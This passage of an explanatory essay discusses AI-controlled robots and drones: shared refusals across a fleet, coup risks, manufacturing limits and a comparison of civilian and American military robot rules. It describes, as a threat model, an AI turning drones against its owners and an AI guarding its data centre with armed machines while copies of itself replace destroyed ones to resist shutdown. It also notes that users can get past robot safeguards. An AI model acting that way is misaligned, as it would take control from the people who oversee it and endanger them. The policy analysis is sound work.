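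Machines running the same model can share refusals as well as failures. If 100 officers decide independently whether to follow an unlawful order, at least one will probably refuse, but in a fleet running one model, either every machine or none may refuse. A model that reliably refused such orders could therefore protect a country better than its soldiers do. The robot tests give little reason to expect that reliability yet, and whoever controls the software could remove the refusal with an update.

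Davidson and his co-authors want rules that forbid AI systems to assist in coups, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and access for several independent bodies. Spreading control among institutions would have the same effect as splitting the fleet among three models, because no single order would move every machine. The number of people these machines need also limits the danger for now. Even a small Ukrainian drone needs a crew whose members can refuse, and a drone cannot guard a ministry or make arrests.

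### Fuel, factories and ammunition

Machines take longer to copy than software. A one-terabyte model can be copied over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. A drone needs a factory, workers and parts, and a government can inspect the factory or cut off the parts. Even so, Ukraine built about 5,500 drones a day in 2024. But people have to load, charge and repair them, and opponents can see them and shoot them down.

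These limits greatly reduce the risk of losing control. An AI that turned a fleet of drones against its owners might manage only one mission unless people supplied more ammunition. The limits do little against accidents, because one missile can destroy an airliner. They mainly limit the scale of misuse, because the user provides the fuel, parts and staff. Users may also get around a model's safeguards, as researchers have done with commercial robots.

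An AI that controlled armed machines around a data centre could make it dangerous for people to disconnect its servers, while copies of its software elsewhere replaced any copies people destroyed. Together, the armed machines and the copies pose a greater risk than either alone, and the risk grows if robots take over the loading and repair work.

### Rules for civilian and armed robots

Rules about some of these dangers apply to civilian robots but not to armed ones. Perlo and colleagues review the civilian rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The table compares some of them with the position for American weapons.

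| | Civilian machines | American autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Lost radio link | British drones must be able to return safely to the ground | Must break off or get further input if they cannot finish within the intended time and area |
| Testing | Outside bodies check machines under the EU's Machinery Regulation | The Pentagon tests its own weapons |
| Range of action | The EU forbids actions beyond a machine's defined task and space | The commander sets the limits |
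| Identification | American drones must broadcast their identity and location | No comparable duty to broadcast |
| Records | The EU requires data on safety decisions for a year | The Senate committee's bill would require records of target selection |

Some of the differences are reasonable, because a weapon that broadcast its location would soon be destroyed. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for poor records, since an army can keep good records and classify them.

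Civilian rules also have gaps. Perlo and colleagues find no suitable way to certify a robot that moves freely between homes, shops and streets, and no obvious regulator to do it. Drone rules mostly assume a pilot or a planned route. The EU requires makers to be able to correct a machine at all times, but it is unclear whether that means intervening at once or sending an update later. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, considers slow rule-making a greater danger than any single technical fault. China issued a system of standards for humanoid robots in February 2026.

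Every robot of the same model can share a hidden flaw that certification missed, so shared failures need a separate rule. Aviation regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. A robot regulator could similarly require makers to be able to halt a whole model line. However, a hacker or the leader of a coup might try to use that switch, so no single person should be able to operate it.
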